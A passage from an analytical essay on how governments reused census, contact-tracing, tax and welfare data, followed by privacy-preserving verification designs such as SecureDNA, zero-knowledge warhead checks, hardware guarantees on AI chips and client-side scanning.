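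The systems did harm even where nobody searched them. Context's *A year on, Afghans hide out fearing death by data* describes people who were still hiding a year after the Taliban takeover because they feared the databases.

### Census data and Japanese Americans

The 1940 American census recorded race, and the law promised confidentiality. Two days after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the Census Bureau published the first of several special reports on people of Japanese ancestry. In January 1942 it supplied counts of Japanese Americans by census tract, and it later provided maps showing how many lived on each city block. It also sent a senior statistician, Calvert Dedrick, to San Francisco to help the army remove Japanese Americans from their homes. The government then interned about 120,000 people, most of them American citizens.

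Seltzer and Anderson wrote in 2001 that there was no definitive proof the Census Bureau had released names. They later found proof that in 1943 it gave the Treasury the names and addresses of 79 people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area. This was legal by then because Congress had suspended census confidentiality for the war. But the internment had not required names, because soldiers knew from block counts where to go and could learn the rest by asking neighbours or knocking on doors.

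### Two pandemic systems

In March 2020 Singapore launched TraceTogether, a phone app that recorded which other users had been nearby, and ministers said the data would be used only to trace Covid-19 contacts. In January 2021, when nearly four in five residents had joined, a minister told parliament that the police could demand the data under the ordinary criminal procedure law and had done so once, in a murder case. That law had applied to the data from the start, despite the ministers' promise. After a public outcry, parliament limited police access to investigations of seven kinds of serious crime. The government shut the system down in 2023 and deleted the data, except for the records from the murder case.

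During the Covid-19 pandemic, a green health code on a phone let people in China travel and enter buildings, while a red one meant quarantine. In spring 2022, several rural banks in Henan province froze their customers' deposits. In June, customers who tried to go to the provincial capital, Zhengzhou, to protest found that their codes had turned red. The city's disciplinary authorities found that officials had given red codes to 1,317 depositors, and punished five people. The officials needed no new equipment or law, because they already controlled a system that could restrict people's movement.

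### Linking American federal records

American tax law keeps returns confidential, with limited exceptions. The Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* explains that one exception allows disclosures to officials investigating crimes unrelated to tax. In 2025 the tax agency, the IRS, agreed to share information under this exception with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports people. That August, ICE asked for data on 1.28 million people, and the IRS matched 47,289 of them.

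The checks on ICE's requests were weak. A valid request must give each taxpayer's name and address, but most of ICE's requests did not. Law & Crime's *IRS violated internal rules over 42,000 times by giving ICE taxpayer information* reports that Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly concluded in February 2026 that the IRS had broken the law about 42,695 times. That is about nine in ten of the matches. Some requests gave the address as "Unknown Address", and the judge remarked that "Don't Care 12345" would also have worked. Bloomberg Government's *IRS Defends ICE Data Sharing on Appeal, Despite Disclosure Error* reports that in fewer than 5 per cent of the matches, the IRS also mistakenly filled in address details that ICE lacked.

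The courts have partly stopped the IRS from sharing taxpayer data with ICE. Judge Kollar-Kotelly blocked further transfers in November 2025, and an appeals court in Washington upheld her order in September 2026, saying that the procedure "indisputably contravenes" the tax code (FedScoop, *Appeals court keeps block on IRS from sharing taxpayer data with ICE*). In a separate case in February 2026, the same court had refused to suspend the data-sharing agreement itself, which therefore remains in place (Bloomberg Government, *IRS Info Sharing for ICE Enforcement Withstands Court Appeal*, 2026). In Massachusetts, Judge Indira Talwani barred ICE from using the data it already held and ordered it to send a copy of her ruling to the employee whose computer held the data (FedScoop, *Federal judge blocks ICE from using IRS taxpayer data in enforcement*, 2026). The government's appeal of her order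 was still pending in August 2026 (Shaw, *Gov urges 1st Circuit to lift block on IRS-ICE data sharing*, 2026).

Welfare records have had less protection. According to court filings described in *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* (Joffe-Block, 2026), officials running Medicaid, which pays for health care for people on low incomes, improperly gave ICE data about millions of people, and ICE passed it to Palantir. A California judge has limited how ICE may use Medicaid data. In September 2026 he told the two sides to agree on exactly what his order covers, according to *Calif. Judge Seeks Clearer Limits On ICE Use Of Medicaid Data* (Lotshaw, 2026).

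Later that month Judge James Boasberg declined to stop the Department of Homeland Security, which includes ICE, from receiving records of families on cash welfare. He did not rule on whether the sharing is lawful, according to *Boasberg Hands Trump Admin a Win in Fight Over DHS Access* (2026) in the conservative outlet RedState. He found it plausible that frightened families would leave the programme, as the states that sued had predicted, but said the states had not proved it. A New York judge refused a request from non-profit groups to block such sharing for a similar reason, according to Law360's *NY Judge Won't Block HHS Sharing Of Aid Recipients' Info*.

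The challengers did best where a detailed statute forbade the disclosure, and worst where they had to prove harm before it happened. In the tax, Medicaid and cash-welfare cases, agencies had already transferred the data before any court ruled. A judge can forbid an agency to use an address, but it is hard to check whether anyone has remembered or copied it.

### Systems that governments closed or limited

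The Stasi's files could have been very useful to whoever governed East Germany next. In December 1989, crowds began occupying its offices to stop officers from shredding the files. Early in 1990, the opposition and the government agreed to destroy the magnetic tapes, which held a quickly searchable index of people, but to keep the paper files. A 1991 law gave people the right to read their own files and largely barred intelligence services from using them. It also let public employers check whether staff had been informers, a new use of the data that an elected parliament had openly debated.

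In 2014 the European Union's highest court struck down a directive that made telephone and internet companies keep records of everyone's communications, though not their content, for six months to two years. The court objected that the directive covered people with no connection to crime and did not adequately limit who could see the data. But Britain passed a replacement law about three months later, and in 2020 the same court allowed general retention for a limited period when a state faces a serious threat to national security.

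Britain has also closed a system completely. A new government abolished identity cards in 2010 and destroyed the disks holding the National Identity Register early the next year. Only about 15,000 people had cards, and no other service depended on them. No government has tried this with a register that taxes, pensions and hospitals rely on.

### What made reuse easy or hard

Linking names across databases helped most directly. ICE had lists of people it wanted to find and the tax agency had addresses, and each list was much less useful without the other. An 1884 census at the San Carlos reservation in Arizona made a cruder link by giving each man a numbered brass tag that he had to wear at all times. Seltzer and Anderson quote an officer's memoir in which an investigator looking for deer poachers identified the culprits by walking down a line of men and reading their tags. Bostrom's freedom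 tag would also link a person's body to a file.

The longer a surveillance system keeps its records, the more time there is for a hostile government to gain control of them. Singapore's police used data from the TraceTogether contact-tracing app within a year of its launch, and the United States used its census against Japanese Americans after 20 months. In Rwanda the gap was about 60 years. The Belgian colonial government used registers in the 1930s to fix people's identities as Hutu or Tutsi, and the organisers of the 1994 genocide used the same system to plan killings. Deleting old records reduces what a hostile government can use, though it doesn't make such a government less likely to take power. TraceTogether deleted contacts from phones after 25 days, so a hostile government would have found less than a month of them.

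The effect of central storage is less clear. After the war the Dutch deliberately kept their population register decentralised, which would slow down a thief or a foreign hacker. But Rwanda's registers were also held in local offices, and this gave no protection once the organisers of the genocide controlled those offices. In Henan, local officials themselves abused the system.

Legal limits worked when someone outside the agency could enforce them, and failed most often in emergencies. Seltzer and Anderson note that the United States set aside census confidentiality in both world wars, and that in early 1942 the head of the Census Bureau was willing to ignore the law before Congress had changed it. They conclude that bureaucratic opportunism and professional zeal drove officials like him and Lentz more than ideology or fear did. Some of these officials offered their help before anyone demanded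 it, which weakens the hope that a guardian's staff would resist a bad order.

Not collecting sensitive data is the safest way to prevent its reuse. The Dutch removed religion from the census and the population register soon after the war, and a 1978 French law forbade computer files on people's race, politics, religion or trade union membership. But such data can also reveal discrimination, and some vulnerable groups want governments to collect it. Survey organisers can instead store names separately from answers. One survey kept the file linking them in a foreign country, beyond the reach of domestic courts. Technical limits on what a system can learn restrict reuse further.

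### What the cases cannot show

These cases were chosen because reuse happened or somebody feared it, so they don't show how often it happens. Seltzer and Anderson list ten documented misuses or attempted misuses of population data, six of them connected with the Holocaust, and warn that the twentieth-century cases are not necessarily representative. Their *Statistical Confidentiality and Human Rights* points to a longer catalogue of incidents that they published in 2008. Even a complete catalogue would not give a rate of misuse, because that also requires counting the systems that nobody misused. Most countries have held censuses for generations, and most of those censuses were probably never misused.

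To estimate the rate of serious misuse, researchers would have to choose systems without knowing what became of them. If they found no serious misuse in a sample of 300, a rate above 1 per cent would be unlikely, as with inspectors' random checks of chips. They would still miss secret misuse and the effects of systems that people were too afraid to join. One of the Afghans in Context's article, for example, never applied for an electronic identity card.

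The cases also don't show what would have happened without the data. Seltzer and Anderson expect that a government without such data may still commit the abuse, but less efficiently. The cases therefore can't establish the probability of tyranny that premise 6 requires. They do show that reuse has happened under dictatorships, occupations and democracies, often without new technology.

### Registers of things and records of people

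Some of the monitoring described earlier records objects and some records what people do and think, so how much these cases matter to a guardian depends on which kinds it uses.

| Record | What it reveals about people | What a hostile government could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts of plutonium and enriched uranium | Very little, beyond who runs the plants | Locate stocks to seize or attack |
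| Register of AI chip clusters | Mostly which companies own them | Steal business secrets, seize or bomb data centres |
| Orders for synthetic DNA | Who is doing which kind of biology | Copy research, harass particular laboratories |
| Interviews and job records of AI researchers | Where thousands of named specialists work, and on what | Recruit, threaten or kill them |
| Messages to chatbots | Health, beliefs, worries and plans | Identify opponents |
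| High-tech panopticon | Almost everything | Nearly all of the above, for everyone |

A later government would find it hard to use a list of fuel rods against a religious minority, because the list contains little information about people. That protection does not depend on anybody keeping a promise. A guardian would have to keep accounts of fissile material for as long as the material exists, and keeping records that long is much less dangerous when they contain so little personal information.

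Registers of things can also do harm, though usually to states and companies. In 1999 American newspapers reported that the United States had used the UN weapons inspectors in Iraq as cover for eavesdropping on Iraqi military communications. This gave Iraq a real grievance and other governments a reason to suspect inspectors. A government could likewise use a chip register to choose bombing targets, which would make some states unwilling to fill it in honestly.

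MIRI's draft agreement would combine a chip register with interviews of researchers and records of where skilled people work. The interviews and employment records are much closer to the Dutch lists than the chip register is, because they attach names and workplaces to a group that a later ruler might want to find. If AI training becomes efficient enough for the limit to fall from 16 chips to one, the chip register will also become a list of people and what they have at home.

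## Monitoring designs that limit what the watcher learns

Some checks need more sensitive data than a list of fuel rods. A DNA company has to compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences, and an arms inspector has to confirm that a sealed object is a real warhead. Engineers have therefore looked for ways to answer one question about a secret without revealing the secret itself.

Bostrom suggests that a surveillance system should run only with the permission of several independent parties, and that each decision-maker should receive only the information she legitimately needs, with names and faces removed where the purpose allows. He calls this structured transparency. He thinks there may be no fundamental barrier to a system that does its official job very well and is also "somewhat resistant" to other uses, but he leaves open how likely anyone is to achieve it.

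### Five components

*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) turns the idea into a general framework that divides the problem into five parts. One example is a bomb-sniffing dog, which shows only whether a bag contains explosives, while an officer who opens the bag sees everything in it.

| Component | What it guarantees | Example |
|---|---|---|
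| Input privacy | People can process information without seeing it | A postal service delivers a sealed envelope |
| Output privacy | Nobody can work back from the result to the private data | A statistics office adds small random errors to its averages, so that nobody can deduce one household's income |
| Input verification | The information comes from the source it claims | The writer signs the letter |
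| Output verification | Whoever processed the information did so correctly | An auditor checks a company's payroll against the tax code |
| Flow governance | No single party can change who learns what | A safe-deposit box opens only with several keys |

Without special tools, these goals conflict. A driver's licence proves a customer's age to a barman but also shows him her address, because he wouldn't trust a date of birth cut out of the card. An auditor who checks for misuse has to see the data, and then somebody has to watch the auditor. Trask and colleagues think cryptography can largely solve both problems. It can't stop a person who legitimately receives information from copying it.

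Output privacy is of limited use to a guardian looking for a plotter, because its random errors hide individuals. That suits a health agency that wants to know how fast a disease is spreading, but the guardian needs to identify one person. The most it can do for privacy is learn nothing about everybody else, which is a matter of input privacy.

### Matching DNA orders without reading them

A company that screens DNA orders has to protect both the customer's sequence, which may be valuable, and the full list of hazards, which could help somebody avoid the check. SecureDNA, a free system that a Swiss-based foundation launched in late 2022, compares the sequence with the list without showing either to the other side. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2024) explains the method.

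The company's software cuts each order into overlapping pieces as short as 30 DNA letters. SecureDNA scrambles these pieces with a secret key, k. Separate computers called keyservers hold the key, which neither the DNA company nor the operator of the hazard database has. The key is needed because short pieces wouldn't be protected by comparing ordinary hashes, scrambled values that are easy to compute from a sequence but hard to reverse, with those on the hazard list. There are only about 10¹⁸ possible sequences of 30 letters, so an attacker with enough computers could hash them all and find the sequence behind each hash.

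The matching has four steps:

1. The company computes the hash of a piece, M, and disguises it by raising it to a random power, β.
2. The keyservers receive M^β, raise it to the power k, and return the result.
3. The company reverses β, which leaves M^k.
4. The company sends M^k to the database, which holds the hazards scrambled with the same key, and learns whether there is a match.

A toy version uses remainders after division by 23. Let M be 3, β be 4 and k be 5. The company computes 3⁴ = 81, which leaves a remainder of 12, and sends 12. The keyservers compute 12⁵, which leaves 18. The company then raises 18 to the power 3, which undoes the exponent β because powers in this example repeat every 11 steps and 4 × 3 = 12 is one more than 11. The result is 13, the same remainder that 3⁵ = 243 leaves. The company has the right answer without knowing k, and the keyservers never saw M. The real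 system uses numbers so large that nobody can find k by trial and error.

The database operator learns how long the order is and whether any piece matches a hazard, but not the sequence. The keyservers also limit how many pieces each company can submit, so nobody can reconstruct the hazard list by submitting every possible piece.

Baum and colleagues tested a prototype on 67 million letters of DNA that companies in the United States, Europe and China had already made. It refused 0.41 per cent of the genes, and they report that every refused gene was closely related to a listed hazard. They expect the system to initially refuse fewer than 100 orders a day worldwide. A laboratory with permission to study a dangerous virus can get its order approved by attaching a certificate from its biosafety officer.

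These are the designers' own results, but outsiders have since examined the security. Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System*, looked for weaknesses in how the parts fit together and did not try to break the cryptography. They found that the servers could not reliably verify whom they were communicating with. An attacker who controlled one server could pose as a DNA company and use its quota to probe the hazard list. Sherman and colleagues rated the risk as low, and the foundation fixed the flaw in the next version.

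They also describe the foundation as the single root of trust. It issues the certificates, releases the software and generates the secret key. Baum and colleagues had written that the key would never exist in one place in the finished system. If the foundation still generates it centrally, customers' privacy depends more on one organisation than the design requires.

### Checking a warhead without seeing inside it

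A state that has promised to dismantle a warhead could hand over a dummy and keep the weapon. Inspectors therefore want proof that the object is real, but the owner can't let them examine it closely, because its design is secret.

One solution is an information barrier, a sealed instrument that measures the object's radiation and shows only a green or a red light. American, Russian and IAEA experts worked on such instruments between 1996 and 2002, and Britain and Norway later built a prototype. But the owner may suspect that the instrument stores the measurements, and the inspectors may suspect that it always shows green. The light also depends on a description of a real warhead, and *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence*, a 2017 paper on another way to test warheads, points out that this description may itself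 be secret.

In 2014 the physicists Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston and the computer scientist Boaz Barak proposed a way to check whether an object is a genuine warhead without recording its secret design. Their method is a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a claim is true while revealing nothing else. It compares the submitted object with a template, a warhead that both sides accept as genuine.

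The inspectors fire neutrons through each object at a grid of detectors. Dense parts stop more neutrons, so the raw counts would form a picture like an X-ray. But before the test, the owner secretly loads each detector with the difference between a fixed total and the count a real warhead would produce there. If the total is 1,000, he preloads 700 where a real warhead would let 300 neutrons through, and 350 where it would let 650 through. If the object is real, every detector ends at about 1,000 and the inspectors see a blank picture. If a dummy lets through 400 neutrons where a warhead lets through 300, that detector shows about 1,100.

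Even the random variation in the counts is uninformative. Neutron counts fluctuate by about the square root of their average. If the preloaded counts fluctuate the same way, the variation is about 32 (the square root of 1,000) everywhere, however much metal is in the way. The dummy's extra 100 counts are about three times this variation.

The owner could still cheat by preloading detectors to suit the dummy, so he must prepare two sets, and the inspectors choose at random which goes behind the template and which behind the submitted object. A set that hides the dummy would expose the cheating if it were placed behind the template, so he has a one in two chance of escaping. After ten rounds with new detectors, his chance is (1/2)¹⁰, or about 1 in 1,000.

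*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) reports a working experiment by a Princeton team, which used ordinary metal objects instead of warheads. The method only checks whether an item matches a template, so a false template would let every matching dummy pass. One suggestion is that inspectors take the template from a randomly chosen missile on active duty.

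Inspectors also need to know which warheads exist. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) presents prototype software that would let a state commit to a secret list of its warheads and later prove facts about the list without publishing it. The state couldn't change the list after committing to it. No treaty uses any of these methods on warheads, and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026.

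### Checking how AI chips are used

Governments have sometimes given up a limit because they could not agree on how to check it. The 1963 test-ban treaty left out underground tests, which would have needed intrusive inspection, according to an article in War on the Rocks. Limits on AI face a similar obstacle because inspectors who could examine everything in a data centre could also steal the model. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* applies structured transparency to this problem. The two countries would define a few narrow claims that outsiders can check, and keep model weights, training data and customers' data to themselves.

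One way to limit what the watcher learns is to build the check into the chip. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) considers a design called FlexHEG, which adds a small "guarantee processor" to each AI chip, inside an enclosure that disables the device if anyone tampers with it. The processor could certify that the chip had taken part in no training run above an agreed size, without disclosing what the chip had been doing. It could also block work that broke the rules.

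A rival would worry about a backdoor, a hidden weakness that the designer can exploit. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two blocs of countries could each supply a guarantee processor built to the same design, and that the device should lock if the processors' outputs differ. Each bloc could then trust the device without trusting the other bloc's processor. As an example, they say this might raise the cost of security from 5 per cent of the chip's price to 10 per cent.

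Factories would need watching too. If inspectors took apart one in every 1,000 finished devices, they would have about a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one of 1,000 compromised devices, and about a 95 per cent chance if there were 3,000. That is useful against a large forbidden project. But Aarne and Petrie say that stealing a powerful model may take only one compromised device, and the chance of sampling that one is 0.1 per cent.

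Another approach is to prove what went into a model. In 2023 Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud proposed that a developer save copies of the model at intervals during training and commit to them, along with the data and the code. An inspector later repeats the training for some randomly chosen intervals to see whether each produces the next saved copy. Models also do slightly better on data they have recently seen, so the inspector can test whether the developer used the recorded data. In small experiments, the checks caught a wide range of attempts to cheat.

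Repeating the training exposes the data and the model to whoever does it. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* therefore proposes doing that work in a room with no outside connections and releasing only the verdict. Alternatively, the developer could compute a zero-knowledge proof. An article in Lawfare explains that this lets one party run an agreed program on its private data and convince another that the result is correct, without revealing anything but the result. Computing such a proof currently takes typically thousands of times as much work as the original calculation, so nobody can do it for a large training run.

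In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), a group of Chinese and Western researchers, sort the options into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. Human inspectors fall under oversight, training records under proof, and FlexHEG under infrastructure. They treat the three as complementary and say that the mechanisms vary in maturity and need more testing. The Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* concludes that checking compliance with rules on AI in data centres looks possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort.

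| Design | Stage in late 2026 | What users still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Private DNA matching | In use since 2022 | The foundation that issues the software, and whoever writes the list |
| Information barriers for warheads | Prototypes | The electronics in the box |
| Zero-knowledge warhead checks | Laboratory experiments | That the template is a real warhead |
| FlexHEG | A proposal, though companies already sell some of the components | The chip's designers and its factory |
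| Training records with repeated samples | Small experiments | The room where inspectors repeat the work |
| Zero-knowledge proofs of training | Far too slow for large models | The mathematics, and the developer's list of models |

### Three keys out of five

SecureDNA also protects its key against its own operators. It divides the key among several keyservers, for example five, so that any three can do the scrambling together, but the shares held by any two reveal nothing about the key. The method, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, can also protect records that somebody may need to open later. Baum and colleagues suggest keeping scrambled records of DNA orders and giving the keys to trusted parties, who would release them only after a catastrophe, to reveal who had ordered the DNA.

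Suppose the key to those records is the number 7. Whoever sets up the system picks a curve that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as f(x) = 7 + 2x + 3x², and gives each of five bodies one point on it. The bodies might be a court, a data-protection authority, a scientific academy, a foreign government and the IAEA.

| Body | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share, f(x) | 12 | 23 | 40 | 63 | 92 |

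Three points fix a curve of this kind. Bodies 1, 2 and 3 can recover the key as 3 × 12 − 3 × 23 + 40 = 7, and any other three can do so with a similar sum. Bodies 1 and 2 alone can't, because every possible third share gives a different key. (Real systems use remainders here too, so that two shares don't even hint at the key's size.)

Splitting the key among five bodies, any three of which can unlock the records together, stops a rogue official, a thief or a single captured institution from opening them alone. If each body has an independent 5 per cent chance of being willing to misuse the records in a given year, the chance that at least three are willing is about 0.12 per cent. Two bodies can also refuse or go out of business without blocking a legitimate request.

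The benefit depends on the bodies being independent. If there is a 1 per cent chance each year that one government can give orders to all five, the total risk rises nearly tenfold, to about 1.1 per cent. Five agencies in one country therefore offer much weaker protection than five bodies under different laws. Split keys also don't prevent three honest bodies from agreeing to something terrible out of fear. The keys protect only what is in the locked store, so an operator who copies the data before locking it doesn't need them.

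Speed is a further constraint. The bodies could take a day to decide on a request after an attack. If a guardian had only hours to prevent one, the bodies would need staff on duty at all times, and those staff would have little time to question the request.

### Lists, laws and hidden sites

Private matching checks for whatever is on a list, so whoever writes the list decides what the watcher learns. Keeping the list secret makes this worse. Baum and colleagues intend that nobody should know all the hazards in SecureDNA's database. This keeps would-be attackers from reading them, but it also keeps outsiders from checking that every entry is a hazard. Trask and colleagues accept the general point, writing that their tools can enforce an ideal flow of information but that one must always ask "ideal for whom?"

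A later government can also change the software or the law. SecureDNA's code is mostly public, so a company could notice an update that sent its orders out unscrambled and refuse to install it, but a law could make that refusal illegal. Rules built into hardware are harder to change. Aarne and Petrie discuss requiring several approvers to agree on any update, with a baseline set of rules that would serve as a fallback and a kind of bill of rights. However, this would also make it harder to change a bad rule that powerful states had written at the start.

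Hidden activity is the largest gap in these designs. The zero-knowledge test examines only the warhead that the owner presents, so it would miss another hidden in a bunker. A training proof covers one model and does not show that the developer has no others. SecureDNA checks only the orders that companies submit, and according to RAND's *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, only a small fraction of the more than 700 known DNA providers have screening that outsiders can identify. Private matching could help a little by letting two governments compare chip sales with a register of data centres and reveal only the chips that appear in one and not the other. Somebody would still have to find those chips by other means.

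### Scanning messages on people's phones

The most thorough public argument over such a design concerns detecting images of child sexual abuse. Many messaging services use end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and the recipient read a message. The company can't see abusive images and so can't report them. With client-side scanning, the phone would check each image before encrypting it.

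In August 2021 Apple announced a system for detecting known child abuse images that limited what Apple itself could learn. An iPhone would compute a hash of each photo on its way to Apple's online storage and compare it with a scrambled list of hashes of known images. The phone's owner couldn't read the list, and neither the phone nor Apple would learn the result of any single comparison. Each match released one share of a split key, so Apple could open the matching photos only once an account had about 30 of them. Employees would then look at the photos before reporting anyone. The list would contain only images supplied by child-protection organisations under at least two governments. Apple put the chance of wrongly flagging an account at one in a trillion per year.

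Supporters of scanning point first to the scale of child sexual abuse. The American clearing house for reports of it received about 36 million in 2023, nearly all from technology companies, and encryption could prevent many of them. Victims have to live with knowing that images of them are still circulating. They argue that a phone can compare images with a list of known ones without revealing anything about ordinary photos or breaking the encryption. In 2022 Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, senior technical officials at GCHQ and its cyber security centre, wrote that they had found no reason why client-side scanning could not be safe in many situations.

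*Bugs in Our Pockets* (2021), by Hal Abelson, Ross Anderson and twelve other security experts, is the best-known reply. They argue that the scanner would search everyone without suspicion, on a device that people own and carry everywhere. Nothing in the technology limits the list to abuse images, so a government could demand that a political poster be added, and the phone's owner couldn't tell. Offenders could alter an image enough to avoid a match, while a malicious sender could craft a harmless-looking image that triggers one. Within weeks of Apple's announcement, researchers had produced pairs of different images with the same hash. The scanner would also give hackers and abusive partners a new way into the phone.

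Apple said it would refuse government demands to extend the list. It paused the plan in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022.

The European Commission had meanwhile proposed, in May 2022, that authorities should be able to order messaging services to look for known child abuse images, new ones, and adults approaching children for sex. Finding the last two requires software that judges content instead of matching it to known images, so errors would be far more common. In November 2023 the European Parliament voted to exclude end-to-end encrypted messages and to allow orders only against people or groups under reasonable suspicion. The member states disagreed for three years before settling on a text without compulsory scanning in November 2025. Companies could already scan voluntarily under a temporary exemption due to expire in April 2026. The text would make that exemption permanent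 and have the Commission reconsider compulsory scanning later. The Parliament and the member states entered 2026 without an agreed law, but neither position would require companies to scan encrypted messages.

The critics have the stronger argument about the list. Apple's safeguards would have worked well against a curious employee or a single corrupt organisation, but its defence against governments was a promise to refuse their demands, and a government can outlaw that refusal. The supporters are right that the harm is severe and that private matching works as they claim for known images, but their case is weaker because the technology can also recognise other images.

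### People and things

Ronald Rivest, one of the inventors of public-key encryption, is an author of both *Bugs in Our Pockets* and the SecureDNA paper. The two papers are consistent, even though the systems they discuss both compare private data with a secret list and can use split keys, because the systems differ in what someone hostile could put on the list. Somebody who captured SecureDNA's list could do real damage by blocking research on a vaccine or a modified crop. But the list can contain only DNA sequences, and a laboratory whose harmless order was refused would notice and complain. A list of images could contain anything that people photograph or share, and a person whose phone silently reported them would not know until the police arrived.

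By that test, the warhead methods are safe because they can't reveal anything about people. Training records are nearly as safe, since they describe what companies do in data centres. Private DNA matching concerns people, but only as buyers of one unusual product. FlexHEG is suitable for large data centres, where its main danger is that the states controlling the rules could use them to cripple a rival. Aarne and Petrie think the rules could probably exempt consumer graphics chips. If more efficient training forced regulators to cover those chips, the guarantee processor would monitor what people do on their own computers, using a list of forbidden programs that somebody else could extend.

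The high-tech panopticon fails the test most clearly. The software in a freedom tag could in principle analyse everything in secret and lock the recordings with split keys. But its operators must be able to expand the list of activities it looks for quickly when a new danger appears, and a ruler could use that ability to add praying or attending a meeting.

A split key also works only if there are few enough alerts for people to review. If three bodies each spent one minute on every one of the 8 million daily false alarms in the earlier example, the work would fill 50,000 eight-hour shifts a day. The bodies would soon automate their approval, which would remove the protection. Refused DNA orders number fewer than 100 a day, so reviewing them would take the same three bodies less than five hours of combined work.
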